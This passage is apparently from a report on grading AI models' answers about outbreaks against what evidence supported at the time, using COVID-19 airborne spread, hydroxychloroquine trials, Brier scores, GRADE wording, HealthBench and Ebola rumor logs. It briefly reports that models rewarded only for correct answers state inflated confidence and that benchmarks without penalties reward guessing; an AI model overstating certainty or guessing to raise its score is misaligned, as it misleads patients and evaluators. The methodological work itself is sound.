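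- **Two outbreak reports.** Investigators have published reports from two kinds of room in which close contact does not easily account for the infections. Jianyun Lu and colleagues described the Guangzhou restaurant, where ten people from three families fell ill, on April 2, 2020. On May 15, Lea Hamner and colleagues reported on a choir practice in Washington state, after which 52 of the other 60 people present became confirmed or probable cases. This gives *e* = May 15.
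- **An outbreak with a comparison group.** Ye Shen and colleagues studied two buses that took worshippers to the same event in eastern China. On the bus with an infected passenger, 23 of the other 67 people caught the virus, and those sitting far away were not clearly safer than those nearby. Nobody on the other bus did. The study appeared on September 1, 2020, so *e* = September 1.

The stricter threshold addresses the WHO's objection to the choir evidence, which was that the singers had sat inches apart and shared snacks. The looser threshold reflects how health authorities usually have to work early in an outbreak, when few investigations can include a comparison.

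Suppose a model's answers changed from "no" to "yes" on July 20, 2020, 77 days before the CDC changed its guidance. The evidence already supported "yes" well under the looser threshold, but under the stricter one the model outran the evidence by 43 days. The table adds three other dates for comparison, all measured against the CDC's change.

| Date the answers changed (*a*) | Verdict if *e* = May 15, 2020 | Verdict if *e* = Sep 1, 2020 |
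|---|---|---|
| Apr 10, 2020 | Outran the evidence by 35 days | Outran the evidence by 144 days |
| Jul 20, 2020 | Supported, 77 days ahead of guidance | Outran the evidence by 43 days |
| Sep 10, 2020 | Supported, 25 days ahead of guidance | Supported, 25 days ahead of guidance |
| Jan 15, 2021 | Lagged by 102 days | Lagged by 102 days |

The choice of *e* changes the verdict only for models that switched in the 109 days between the two thresholds. It does not affect the lag measured here, which depends only on *a* and *c*.

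Choosing *c* can also be awkward. The WHO changed its account in stages, from "cannot be ruled out" in July 2020, to a statement in its December 2020 mask guidance that aerosol spread can occur in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, to the plainer text of April 30, 2021. A model that changed its answer on January 15, 2021 lagged the WHO by 45 days if the December text counts as the change, but was 105 days ahead if only the April text counts.

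A dated answer key needs a separate entry for the CDC's withdrawn draft, covering September 18 to 21, 2020, and noting that the agency disowned it. A model with retrieval that quoted the draft on September 19 reported the official page accurately, and nobody outside the agency could have known about the mistake. A model that still quoted it as CDC guidance on September 25 gave a superseded answer, even though later evidence lent support to the draft.

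### What a correct guess in March 2020 was worth

Hindsight grading, which judges an answer by what researchers established later, differs most from as-of grading on the earliest answers. Suppose four models answer the question "Is COVID-19 airborne?" on March 29, 2020.

| Reply | As-of grade | Hindsight grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's airborne." | Too strong | Correct |
| "No, it isn't airborne." | Too strong | Wrong |
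| "It seems to spread mainly at close range. Spread through room air is possible but unproven." | Correct | Too weak |
| "The WHO says it isn't airborne." | Correct about the WHO | Correct about the WHO |

The reply in the second row outran the evidence even though it repeats an official fact check, because the evidence in the WHO's brief did not support a flat denial. Chinese investigators had not reported airborne spread, which is weaker than having looked carefully and ruled it out, and the brief called for more air sampling. Confident reassurance can outrun the evidence just as alarming claims can, and graders who look only for alarming claims will miss it. The fourth reply avoids this error by attributing its claim, but it would still mislead a user who wanted to know how the disease spreads.

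The first reply should get credit for what could be known at the time. If the model mentioned the laboratory study and said it made airborne spread plausible, it was correct. If it advised opening windows, that was sensible, and Milton was giving similar advice then. The reply should get no credit for certainty, because "Scientists have confirmed it" was false in March 2020, regardless of what they confirmed later.

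Being right early had value, since people who believed the first model would have ventilated their homes months earlier. But a user in March had no way to tell that model from one that repeated every frightening rumor, and one correct claim is little evidence of good judgment. Hindsight grading can reveal good judgment if the test includes many early claims and keeps the ones that proved wrong. A model should lose marks if it treated the eight-hour rumor or the danger of surfaces as settled. If graders select only claims that later became official, as in a test built from guidance changes, the model that makes the boldest claims will always appear to have the best judgment.

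Under hindsight grading, a model that used the word "airborne" in 2020 may also gain marks because a panel later redefined the word. The WHO's 2024 definition of airborne transmission covers infection by inhaling the virus at arm's length, which its March 2020 definition did not necessarily cover. For as-of grading, graders have to use the definitions from the question date as well as the studies.

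In April 2020, VERA Files, a fact-checking group in the Philippines, examined President Rodrigo Duterte's statements that the virus was in the air. It compared them with the WHO's March brief and concluded that the claim "needs context". That verdict has held up better than the WHO's own graphic, which labelled the claim "INCORRECT", because it allowed that airborne spread was possible. But VERA Files was judging the claim against guidance, so if the brief had been as blunt as the graphic, the same method would have produced the wrong verdict.

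### Who chooses the evidence date

The main objection to this scheme is that someone has to choose the date *e*, which reopens the original dispute. An aerosol scientist might choose May 2020, while an infection-control doctor might choose September or later. That choice determines which models' answers are judged reckless.

The objection has merit, and even clerical details can move the date. Jing Cai and colleagues described a cluster of cases at a shopping mall in Wenzhou, China, where the virus seemed to pass between people who had not met. Surfaces could also explain the cluster, but if graders accepted the report, the looser threshold would be met on April 2 instead of May 15. That assumes they date the report to March 12, 2020, as the CDC's 2021 reference list does. The CDC's 2020 list dates it to June 17. Another study on both lists, of airflow in the Guangzhou restaurant, was a preprint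 in April 2020 and a journal article in 2021, so its date would shift by about a year depending on whether preprints count.

A dated expert panel could make the decision instead of the graders. *Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) summarizes a workshop that the US National Academies held in late August 2020. The slides for Butler's talk, *Importance of Understanding The Role of Airborne Transmission in COVID-19* (2020), give the CDC's view on August 26 that the virus spread mainly through droplets, and list critical unknowns. If the workshop's participants had also voted on a precisely worded claim, their vote would now be a useful marker for *e*.

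A grading panel should vote at fixed intervals and publish the split, because experts who must reach consensus may take too long. The WHO began convening its terminology panel in November 2021 and published the result in April 2024, after four meetings and 523 comments on a single draft. Some members still held "mutually exclusive and diametrically opposed positions" at the end. The WHO had chosen open discussion over surveys or formal voting. That may suit an attempt to agree on language, but it doesn't show when opinion shifted. The grading panel's membership should also be settled beforehand, since hospital doctors and aerosol physicists could have voted differently in the summer of 2020.

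Published evidence reviews are another option, though they work better as a check on a threshold than as the threshold itself. They are usually written independently of whoever is testing the models, and many state when their search for studies ended. *COVID-19 Summary SARS-CoV-2 Virus Aerosol Transmission* (2021) covers studies up to November 6, 2020 and states that aerosols "may play a role". Public Health Ontario (2021) went further in its May review, describing the old division between droplet and airborne spread as inaccurate. But reviews arrive late. Both of these came out after the CDC had changed its guidance, so a grader who waited for them would have had no period in which a model could be both ahead of the CDC and supported by the evidence. Even in June 2022, a systematic review in the BMJ by Daphne Duval and colleagues concluded only that long-distance airborne spread might occur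 indoors.

The most practical reply is to report the verdict under several thresholds, as in the table above. A model that outran the evidence under all of them clearly has a problem. If the verdict changes with the threshold, readers can see which standard of proof it depends on. This works only if the graders choose a few thresholds and write them down before they see any model's answers, because with enough thresholds almost any answer will pass one. They should also apply each threshold to the rival explanations. If aerosol spread failed under a standard in July 2020 but spread from contaminated surfaces passed, using that standard would have built the WHO's uneven treatment of the two routes into the test.

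## Hydroxychloroquine, March to July 2020: scoring hedged answers

Unlike the airborne claim, which gained support over time, claims for hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, lost support. In March 2020, small studies raised hopes that it would save people with COVID-19, and in June a large trial ended those hopes. In between, the most careful reply was something like "it might help, though nobody has shown that it does". A grader can't mark that reply with only "yes" and "no" in the answer key, and has to score how much certainty it conveyed and whether the evidence at the time justified that much.

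### From the FDA's authorization to the end of the trials

On March 28, 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized emergency use of hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for people in hospital with COVID-19 who could not join a trial. The agency only had to find it reasonable to believe that the drugs "may be effective" and that their benefits outweighed their risks. The FDA (2020) listed the evidence it had relied on in a memo written when it withdrew the authorization: the drugs had acted against the virus in laboratory dishes, a brief report described improvement in 100 patients in China, and 20 patients in France had lost the virus faster than an untreated group in a comparison that was not randomized. Doctors were already using the drugs widely. Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*,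 cite a group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York City, 59 percent of whom received hydroxychloroquine that March and April.

American specialists were more cautious. On April 11 the Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended the drugs only within clinical trials and rated the evidence "very low". On April 24 the FDA itself warned against using them outside hospitals and trials because they can cause abnormal heart rhythms.

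On May 22 *The Lancet* published what looked like the first large body of evidence. Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, reported on 96,032 patients from 671 hospitals. Of those given hydroxychloroquine alone, 18.0 percent died in hospital, compared with 9.3 percent of those given none of the drugs under study. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the team estimated that the risk of death was about a third higher with the drug. The data came from Surgisphere, a company Desai had founded.

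The WHO was then running Solidarity, a multinational trial in which some patients received hydroxychloroquine. Its executive group decided on May 23 to pause enrollment in that arm and announced the decision on May 25, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Pauses Hydroxychloroquine Arm Of COVID-19 Clinical Trial*. The WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, acknowledged that observational studies of any size are "subject to inherent bias" and described the pause as erring on the side of caution. The British trial RECOVERY did not pause. Its monitoring committee examined the trial's own death figures, also on May 23, found that they did not match the *Lancet* result, and advised the trial to continue. The RECOVERY Trial's *Statement from the Chief Investigators of the Randomised Evaluation of COVid-19 thERapY* (2020) made this public on May 26.

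On June 3 the WHO lifted its pause after finding no reason in the mortality data to change the trial, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID-19 total nears 6.5 million as WHO lifts pause*. On June 4 three of the four *Lancet* authors withdrew the paper. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) explained that the three could no longer vouch for the dataset because Surgisphere had refused to give all of it to independent reviewers. On June 5 RECOVERY announced that hydroxychloroquine had no benefit for hospital patients and stopped giving it to new ones. The FDA revoked its authorization of the drug on June 15.

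The WHO's hydroxychloroquine trial arm has two end dates. *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19): Solidarity Trial and hydroxychloroquine* (WHO, 2020) gives June 17 as the day the WHO announced the stop. On July 4, the WHO (2020) accepted the trial steering committee's formal recommendation to discontinue the arm. Its statement that day, quoted in ITIJ's *Covid-19*, described "little or no reduction" in deaths.

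During these months the WHO was deciding whether to keep testing the drug, a separate question from whether doctors should prescribe it. A June 22 copy of the WHO's *"Solidarity" clinical trial for COVID-19 treatments* (2020) cautions doctors against giving any of the trial's unproven drugs until there is enough evidence. A model that replied on May 26 that "the WHO has told hospitals to stop using hydroxychloroquine" misreported a pause in enrollment, and a June 4 reply that "the WHO backs it again" misreported the restart. The June decision also did not cover using the drug to prevent infection.

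### Wording the claim so that a trial can settle it

The claim to score is "it lowers deaths in hospital patients". The RECOVERY Trial's *Statement from the Chief Investigators of the Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy* (2020) reports that 25.7 percent of 1,542 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 percent of 3,132 assigned to usual care. The hazard ratio, which is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the other, was 1.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.26. This does not quite refute the literal claim, because a ratio of 0.98 would mean 2 percent fewer deaths, but the investigators concluded that the data ruled out any *meaningful* benefit.

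A grader can avoid the quibble by including an effect size in the claim: "Hydroxychloroquine lowers deaths within 28 days by at least a tenth in hospital patients." The June figures and the final ones both rule this out. *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, by Horby, Mafham and colleagues, gives the final figures. Deaths were 27.0 percent in the treated group and 25.0 percent in the other, a ratio of 1.09 with an interval from 0.97 to 1.23. When Axfors and colleagues pooled 26 trials covering 10,012 patients, the odds of death were 11 percent higher with the drug, with an interval from 2 to 20 percent higher, which excludes even a small benefit. RECOVERY and Solidarity, which used relatively high doses, supplied about two thirds of those patients, so the finding of harm may depend on the dose.

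The words "in hospital patients" also matter, because "It does nothing for anyone with COVID-19" went further than the hospital trials did. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* tested the drug on people at higher risk who were ill at home. It found no sign of fewer hospital admissions or deaths, but regulators had closed the arm early, and there were too few of either to tell whether the drug helped. Patients given the drug felt recovered about two days sooner, although only about a tenth of those tested had COVID-19.

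### Two ways to score a probability

Suppose for now that each reply states a probability *p* that the claim is true. The outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is (*p* − outcome)². The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reply gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better for both.

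| Stated probability | Brier score, claim false | Log score, claim false | Brier score, claim true | Log score, claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The claim proved false, so the columns for a false claim apply. Under the Brier score, a reply that gave the claim a probability of 0.9 receives about twenty times the penalty of one that gave it 0.2, and under the log score about ten times.

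Both scores are *proper*, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to the claim. If a model assigns the claim a 0.3 chance of being true and states *p*, its expected Brier score is 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.3. Plain distance from the outcome is not proper. The same model's expected distance is 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*, or 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is smallest at *p* = 0, so it would score best by answering "certainly not", which conceals its uncertainty.

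The two scores differ mainly in how they penalize extreme confidence. A reply that assigns a probability of 0.99 to a false claim gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a log score of 4.6. At a probability of 1, the log penalty is infinite. Such a severe penalty may be appropriate for answers about a dangerous drug. But when someone has to infer the probability from the wording of a sentence, a single "definitely" could decide the whole test, so the Brier score seems safer for ordinary prose.

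### Scoring against what was knowable in April

These scores use the outcome, so they grade with hindsight. For as-of grading, a panel can supply a probability *q* that reflects the evidence on the question date. If the claim is true with probability *q*, the expected Brier score of a reply at *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the uncertainty that nobody could have removed that day, and (*p* − *q*)² is what the reply adds by departing from the evidence. Suppose a panel in mid-April 2020 had settled on *q* = 0.3, since most drugs that work in a dish fail in patients. A reply at 0.3 then has an expected score of 0.21, all from the first term. A reply at 0.9 has an expected score of 0.57, of which 0.36 comes from departing from the evidence. A flat "no", at 0, has an expected score of 0.30. The flat "no" is the best possible answer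 in hindsight, but it was more certain than the evidence in April justified.

The panel would not have agreed on a single figure. If its members' figures had ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, the avoidable part would be at most 0.04 for a reply at 0.3 and at least 0.16 for one at 0.9. The reply at 0.3 therefore ranks higher whichever member's figure is used. The order of replies at 0.2 and 0.4 would depend on the figure chosen, so graders shouldn't report a ranking for them.

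Deciding what the panel should have known is harder. Some of the FDA's reasons for changing its position came from evidence it already had in March. Studies had suggested that the drug builds up in the lungs to levels that stop the virus in a dish. FDA pharmacologists later objected that the dish measurements should be compared with the concentration of free drug outside cells, which was far too low at the authorized doses. An able model could have made this argument in April and answered 0.1. It would lose 0.04 for disagreeing with a panel that had missed the point, a small but unfair penalty. A sensible remedy is to let the panel read the argument without the model's name and revise *q* if persuaded.

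The *Lancet* paper shows how the two kinds of grading can differ. Suppose a model read it on May 23 and lowered its estimate from 0.3 to 0.05. Its hindsight score would improve from 0.09 to 0.0025 because of data that the paper's own authors disowned twelve days later. A panel might reasonably have moved only to 0.2, since the evidence was still disputed. The paper itself called for randomized trials before any conclusion. Critics quoted by Health Policy Watch, including the malaria researcher James Watson, objected within days that sicker patients had been more likely to get the drug and that the paper had not adequately adjusted for this. The French microbiologist Didier Raoult, a prominent advocate of the drug, pointed to small randomized trials with favorable results. Measured against the panel's 0.2, a model that stayed at 0.3 would lose 0.01 and the model that dropped to 0.05 would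 lose about 0.02, so the drop was slightly the worse response even though it landed nearer the truth.

A reply that repeated the paper's main figure, "It raises the risk of death by a third," scores worse because that increase is outside RECOVERY's interval, which stops at 26 percent. A reply that cited the paper after its retraction on June 4 should also lose a mark for its source, even if the reply's conclusion was sound. FDA reviewers had looked at the study in May, but the agency left it out of the June memo because of the retraction.

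### Turning "may help" into a number

Most health replies contain no probabilities. They use hedges, words such as "may", "probably" or "limited evidence" that lower the stated certainty of a claim, and someone has to translate these into probabilities. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Kent proposed fixed meanings, with "probable" at about 75 percent, but readers don't memorize such definitions. In a study by Peter Knapp and colleagues (2004), patients who read that constipation was a "common" side effect of a cholesterol drug put their own risk at 34 percent on average. Under the European convention for drug leaflets, "common" means between 1 and 10 percent.

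"Hydroxychloroquine may lower deaths" is especially hard to score because "may" expresses possibility without indicating how likely it is. If one reader takes it as 0.2 and another as 0.6, its Brier score is 0.04 or 0.36, a ninefold difference due entirely to the readers' interpretations. Measured against a panel's estimate of 0.3, the avoidable part is 0.01 or 0.09.

A judge model can cheaply convert hedged phrases into probabilities, but hindsight can bias its numbers. Catarina Belem and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked models what probability a speaker had in mind when using phrases such as "probable" or "unlikely". Most of the models gave averages close to people's, but they gave higher numbers when the statement was true, even though the speaker's words were the same. Because hydroxychloroquine is now known to have failed,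 a judge model in 2026 may assign "may help" in an April 2020 answer a lower probability than a reader would have at the time, which would make the answer look more accurate than it was. Replacing the drug's name before the judge sees the sentence ("Drug X may lower deaths in hospital patients with disease Y") should remove most of this effect. Using several readers and reporting the spread of their numbers would show how much a score depends on the conversion.

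Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that the models of the time mostly gave round figures between 80 and 100 percent and were right less often than that. Rewarding models only for correct answers tends to make their stated confidence less reliable. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score for stated confidence to the reward, which improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. But a user who asks about a drug reads the sentences, so a well-calibrated number is of little use to them if the prose beside it is more confident.

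### GRADE ratings as a target for wording

Medicine already has a system for matching words to evidence, called GRADE, which avoids some of this translation. It sorts the evidence for each effect into four levels of certainty. Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high" and observational evidence usually starts at "low". Raters then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect comparisons, imprecision or signs of unpublished studies. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance if the effect is very large. Nancy Santesso and colleagues (2020) published standard wording for each level, which the table applies to this claim.

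| Certainty | Standard wording for a benefit | Standard wording for no important effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | The drug lowers deaths | The drug makes little or no difference to deaths |
| Moderate | The drug probably lowers deaths | The drug probably makes little or no difference |
| Low | The drug may lower deaths | The drug may make little or no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

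On April 11, 2020, the Infectious Diseases Society's rating for the certainty of the evidence on hydroxychloroquine was "very low", so a model should have answered that "the evidence is very uncertain". "It probably helps" was two levels too strong. The rating described how much anyone could conclude from the studies, not how likely the drug was to work. A reply that turned "very low certainty" into "very low chance of benefit" would have been wrong, but the error is easy to miss because the claim that the drug helps later proved false.

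"It may lower deaths" is hard to score. Under GRADE's conventions, "may" signals low certainty, one level above the evidence's rating at the time. But the FDA had used almost the same words in March, when the legal standard was only that the drug "may be effective". "The FDA has concluded that it may be effective" was therefore accurate until June 15. Without the attribution, "it may be effective" slightly overstated the evidence.

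The evidence for scoring answers changed after June 5. One large trial had reported preliminary results, with follow-up complete for just over 80 percent of patients. The doctors knew who was getting the drug, but in its memo the FDA considered this a minor weakness, since a death is hard to misjudge. An answer that the drug "probably makes little or no difference" to deaths was defensible, and so was the same answer without "probably." By February 2021, a Cochrane review led by Bhagteshwar Singh had rated the evidence on deaths as high certainty, and from then on "probably" was a little too weak.

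Graders can check answers against GRADE ratings, which are set by people with no stake in the models under test. But the ratings come too late for the first weeks of an outbreak, and expert panels can rate the same studies differently. GRADE also covers only evidence about effects, so it is less useful for claims such as where a virus came from. It seems best to use a published rating where one exists for the question date and to ask a panel for *q* otherwise.

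### Why a hedge on everything has to cost something

A model could avoid every large penalty by always hedging. At *p* = 0.5, its Brier score is 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. That is better than the 0.81 for a confident mistake, but a doctor who asked in April and again in late June would have received the same answer both times. The test therefore needs claims that deserve a firm answer. The table gives the avoidable part of the score, (*p* − *q*)², for three imaginary models, with illustrative values of *q*.

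| Claim and question date | Panel's *q* | Always says 0.5 | Follows the evidence | Overclaims in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers hospital deaths by a tenth, Apr 15, 2020 | 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.010 (says 0.40) | 0.360 (says 0.90) |
| Lowers hospital deaths by a tenth, Jun 20, 2020 | 0.02 | 0.230 | 0.001 (says 0.05) | 0.001 (says 0.05) |
| Can disturb the heart's rhythm, Jun 20, 2020 | 0.99 | 0.240 | 0.002 (says 0.95) | 0.002 (says 0.95) |
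| Average | | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.121 |

The model that hedges on everything scores worst overall, below even the model that was badly overconfident in April. On the April claim alone, it would have scored much higher than the overconfident model. The mix of settled and unsettled claims can therefore change which model scores best, so a benchmark should report results for the two kinds separately.

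Another way to discourage hedging is to let the model decline to answer and to deduct points for wrong answers. Adam Kalai and colleagues propose this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 (the paper prints 2), and 9 points at *t* = 0.9.

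Ordinary grading corresponds to *t* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, so guessing always raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model that follows the panel is asked, "Does hydroxychloroquine lower hospital deaths by at least a tenth?" Under the rule, its best answer in April is "no", with confidence 0.7. By June 20, its confidence in "no" is 0.98.

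| Question date | Expected points at *t* = 0 | At *t* = 0.5 | At *t* = 0.75 | At *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 15, 2020 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| Jun 20, 2020 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

If the threshold is 0.75 or higher, the model should decline to answer in April and answer in June. A model that declines on both dates scores 0 each time and misses out on nearly a full point in June.

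Choosing *t* requires a judgment about harm. Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty would ideally reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. They argue that stating the threshold matters more than choosing the perfect one, since a model told the threshold can adapt to it. For a drug with known heart risks and no proven benefit, a high threshold for "yes" seems right. A high threshold for "no" is harder to defend, because a wrongly discouraged patient can usually still join a trial. A benchmark could set two thresholds, although the arithmetic above assumes one.

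*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the threshold rule and the Brier score are closely related. If all the points are multiplied by 1 − *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. A model that states confidence *p* would answer at every threshold below *p* and decline at every one above it. Summed over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its points are *p* − *p*²/2 if the answer is right and −*p*²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − *p*)² and −*p*², which is one point for a right answer, or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. The Brier score therefore suits a service whose users differ widely in how much error they can tolerate, while a single threshold suits one with a known use, such as a hospital's drug desk.

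Neither method distinguishes between "I don't know" and "nobody knows yet". In April 2020 "nobody knows yet" was correct and useful, because a patient could learn from it that a trial was the best place to take the drug. Under the scheme Wei and colleagues used for trivia, a grader would probably mark both answers "not attempted". An outbreak test can fix this by asking directly about the evidence ("Have trials shown that it lowers deaths?"), with "no, not yet" as the reference answer for April.

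### How HealthBench handles uncertainty

HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark introduced earlier, instead scores each reply against a set of criteria. Rahul Arora and colleagues (2025) built it from 5,000 conversations, for which 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A judge model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the maximum possible. For a question about hydroxychloroquine in April 2020, a physician might have assigned 5 points for stating that no good trial had shown a benefit, 3 for mentioning heart risks, 2 for suggesting a trial and −4 for recommending the drug outright. A reply that met the first two criteria but also recommended the drug would score (5 + 3 − 4)/10, or 40 percent.

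About a fifth of the conversations (1,071) belong to the theme "responding under uncertainty". Physicians sorted them by whether the uncertainty could be reduced by asking the user for more information, could not be reduced, or was absent. HealthBench uses the last group to guard against blanket hedging, since there is no reason to hedge in those conversations.

The criteria are still coarser than a proper score. "Might help" and "probably helps" could both meet a criterion that requires a reply to acknowledge uncertainty, although they imply quite different probabilities. An April rubric that was never revised would also give its 5 points to a reply that still called the evidence uncertain in late June.

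Scores have risen quickly. In the original results, OpenAI's o3 scored 60 percent and its older GPT-4o scored 32 percent. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, o3 scored 32 percent, and in August 2025 OpenAI reported 46 percent for GPT-5. These totals also cover emergencies, record keeping, tone and much else, so a higher total is only weak evidence that a model has become better at matching its certainty to the evidence. Scores for the uncertainty theme are more relevant, and they would be more useful if reported separately for conversations with and without real uncertainty.

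### What judges and readers do with hedges

All of this assumes that the judge scores a hedge by whether it is justified. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested this assumption by adding phrases of confidence or doubt to replies without changing whether they were correct. Every judge they tried, including GPT-4o, changed some of its verdicts, and phrases of doubt counted against replies the most. Newer judges may be steadier, as GPT-5 was in the experiments with replaced reference answers.

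The bias against hedged answers may start with the human ratings that developers use to train models. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that raters marked down text expressing uncertainty. Jixuan Leng and colleagues (2024) found that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, also tended to prefer replies with high stated confidence, whether or not they were right. A judge's written instructions can add to the bias. Kalai and colleagues point out that the ten-point scale of the benchmark WildBench may place "I don't know" below a "fair" reply that contains invented facts.

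A grader can measure a judge's bias for or against hedged answers with two replies about hydroxychloroquine, "it lowers deaths" and "the evidence is very uncertain". The judge would score each reply twice, once dated April 15, 2020 and once dated June 20, using the answer key for that date. The uncertain reply should score clearly higher in April. In June both should lose marks, the first for a false claim and the second for being too weak. A judge that prefers the firm reply in April is biased against hedging, and one that gives the hedged reply full marks in June is biased toward it.

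The wording of a hedged answer matters as well as its score, because it affects how readers respond. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies opened with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. This is a drawback for medicine, because GRADE's standard wording is impersonal.

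Without such signals, people tend to trust a model's answers too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence reduced the overestimate.

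In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while saying in words that it was uncertain reduced trust more. A reply in late June 2020 could have given RECOVERY's two death rates, 25.7 and 23.5 percent, and explained that the trial had ruled out any worthwhile benefit. That would have given a patient more information than "the evidence is mixed", and probably reduced their trust less.

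## Rumor tracking in the Ebola epidemics of Liberia and Congo: choosing questions and labeling unproven claims

The test questions used so far, such as whether to wear a mask in a shop, are based on official guidance. People in an outbreak also ask about things that guidance doesn't cover, often by repeating something they have heard. In the Ebola epidemics of Liberia (2014 to 2015) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (2018 to 2020), responders kept rumor logs, dated records of what people were saying and asking. The WHO's African office has issued similar reports in 2026. These logs can supply realistic test questions, but they contain many claims that nobody could yet confirm or refute, so the answer key needs more labels than "true" and "false".

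### How DeySay worked in Liberia

Internews, a nonprofit that supports local media, ran the Liberian system and called it DeySay, after the way Liberians talk about rumors. Fluck (2019), in *Managing Misinformation in a Humanitarian Context*, Internews's guide to its method, describes how it worked:

1. UNICEF provided a free text-message number. A network of 2,500 people, including health workers, religious leaders, journalists and Red Cross volunteers, could text in the rumors and questions they heard.
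2. Staff at a central hub analyzed the messages on a dashboard and looked for trends.
3. Medical and cultural experts checked the claims. Internews's method calls for at least two reliable sources for each answer.
4. The hub passed the details to local media, and later also alerted aid workers, who could go door to door.
5. Two weekly newsletters, one for journalists and one for aid organizations, covered the main rumors and how to answer them.

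The Compass for SBC's *Combating Rumors About Ebola* (2021) gives the system's target speed, "as close to real-time as possible", but no measured speed. Because the newsletters were weekly, a written answer could take several days.

George Washington University's *Ebola Risk Communication Project in Liberia* (2016) coded all 142 rumors sent to the tracker, about one message for every 18 people in the network. Nearly 30 percent of the rumors were about new cases, 15 percent were claims that people were profiting from Ebola, and 13 percent concerned problems with prevention measures. In 39 percent, people blamed the Liberian government for the outbreak. A test limited to symptoms and treatment would therefore miss much of what people were talking about.

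*Rumor Spread and Control During the West African Ebola Epidemic in Liberia* (Turner, Lisse and colleagues, 2022) compared DeySay messages with newspapers and radio programs from January 2014 to March 2015. Newspapers carried more rumors, but radio programs more often identified them as rumors. DeySay picked up rumors before they appeared in either, which makes it a promising early source of test questions. However, the comparison covers at most the first six months of DeySay, because Internews's own accounts put its start at October 2014 or early 2015. The comparison also can't show whether DeySay's answers changed what people believed.

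### How the Red Cross collected comments in Congo

The Red Cross system in Congo was much larger. Earle-Richardson, Erlach and colleagues (2021), in *New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola*, analyzed 292,232 comments from August 2018 to February 2020, all from areas with a recent Ebola case. More than 800 volunteers went from home to home in pairs. One talked with the family about Ebola while the other wrote down any question, belief, suggestion or thanks that came up. They did not interview people or follow a questionnaire.

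Supervisors gathered the forms, and data managers typed the comments into a spreadsheet. Local volunteers and Red Cross staff then gave each comment one or more codes, such as "Ebola does not exist" or "vaccine suspicions". CDC staff reviewed all the codes, and the coders settled disagreements in weekly calls. About 35 percent of the coded comments were statements, 29 percent questions and 27 percent suggestions. The most common theme, at 18 percent, was the course of the epidemic and whether Ebola was real. Diagnosis and treatment made up 15 percent, and vaccination 11 percent.

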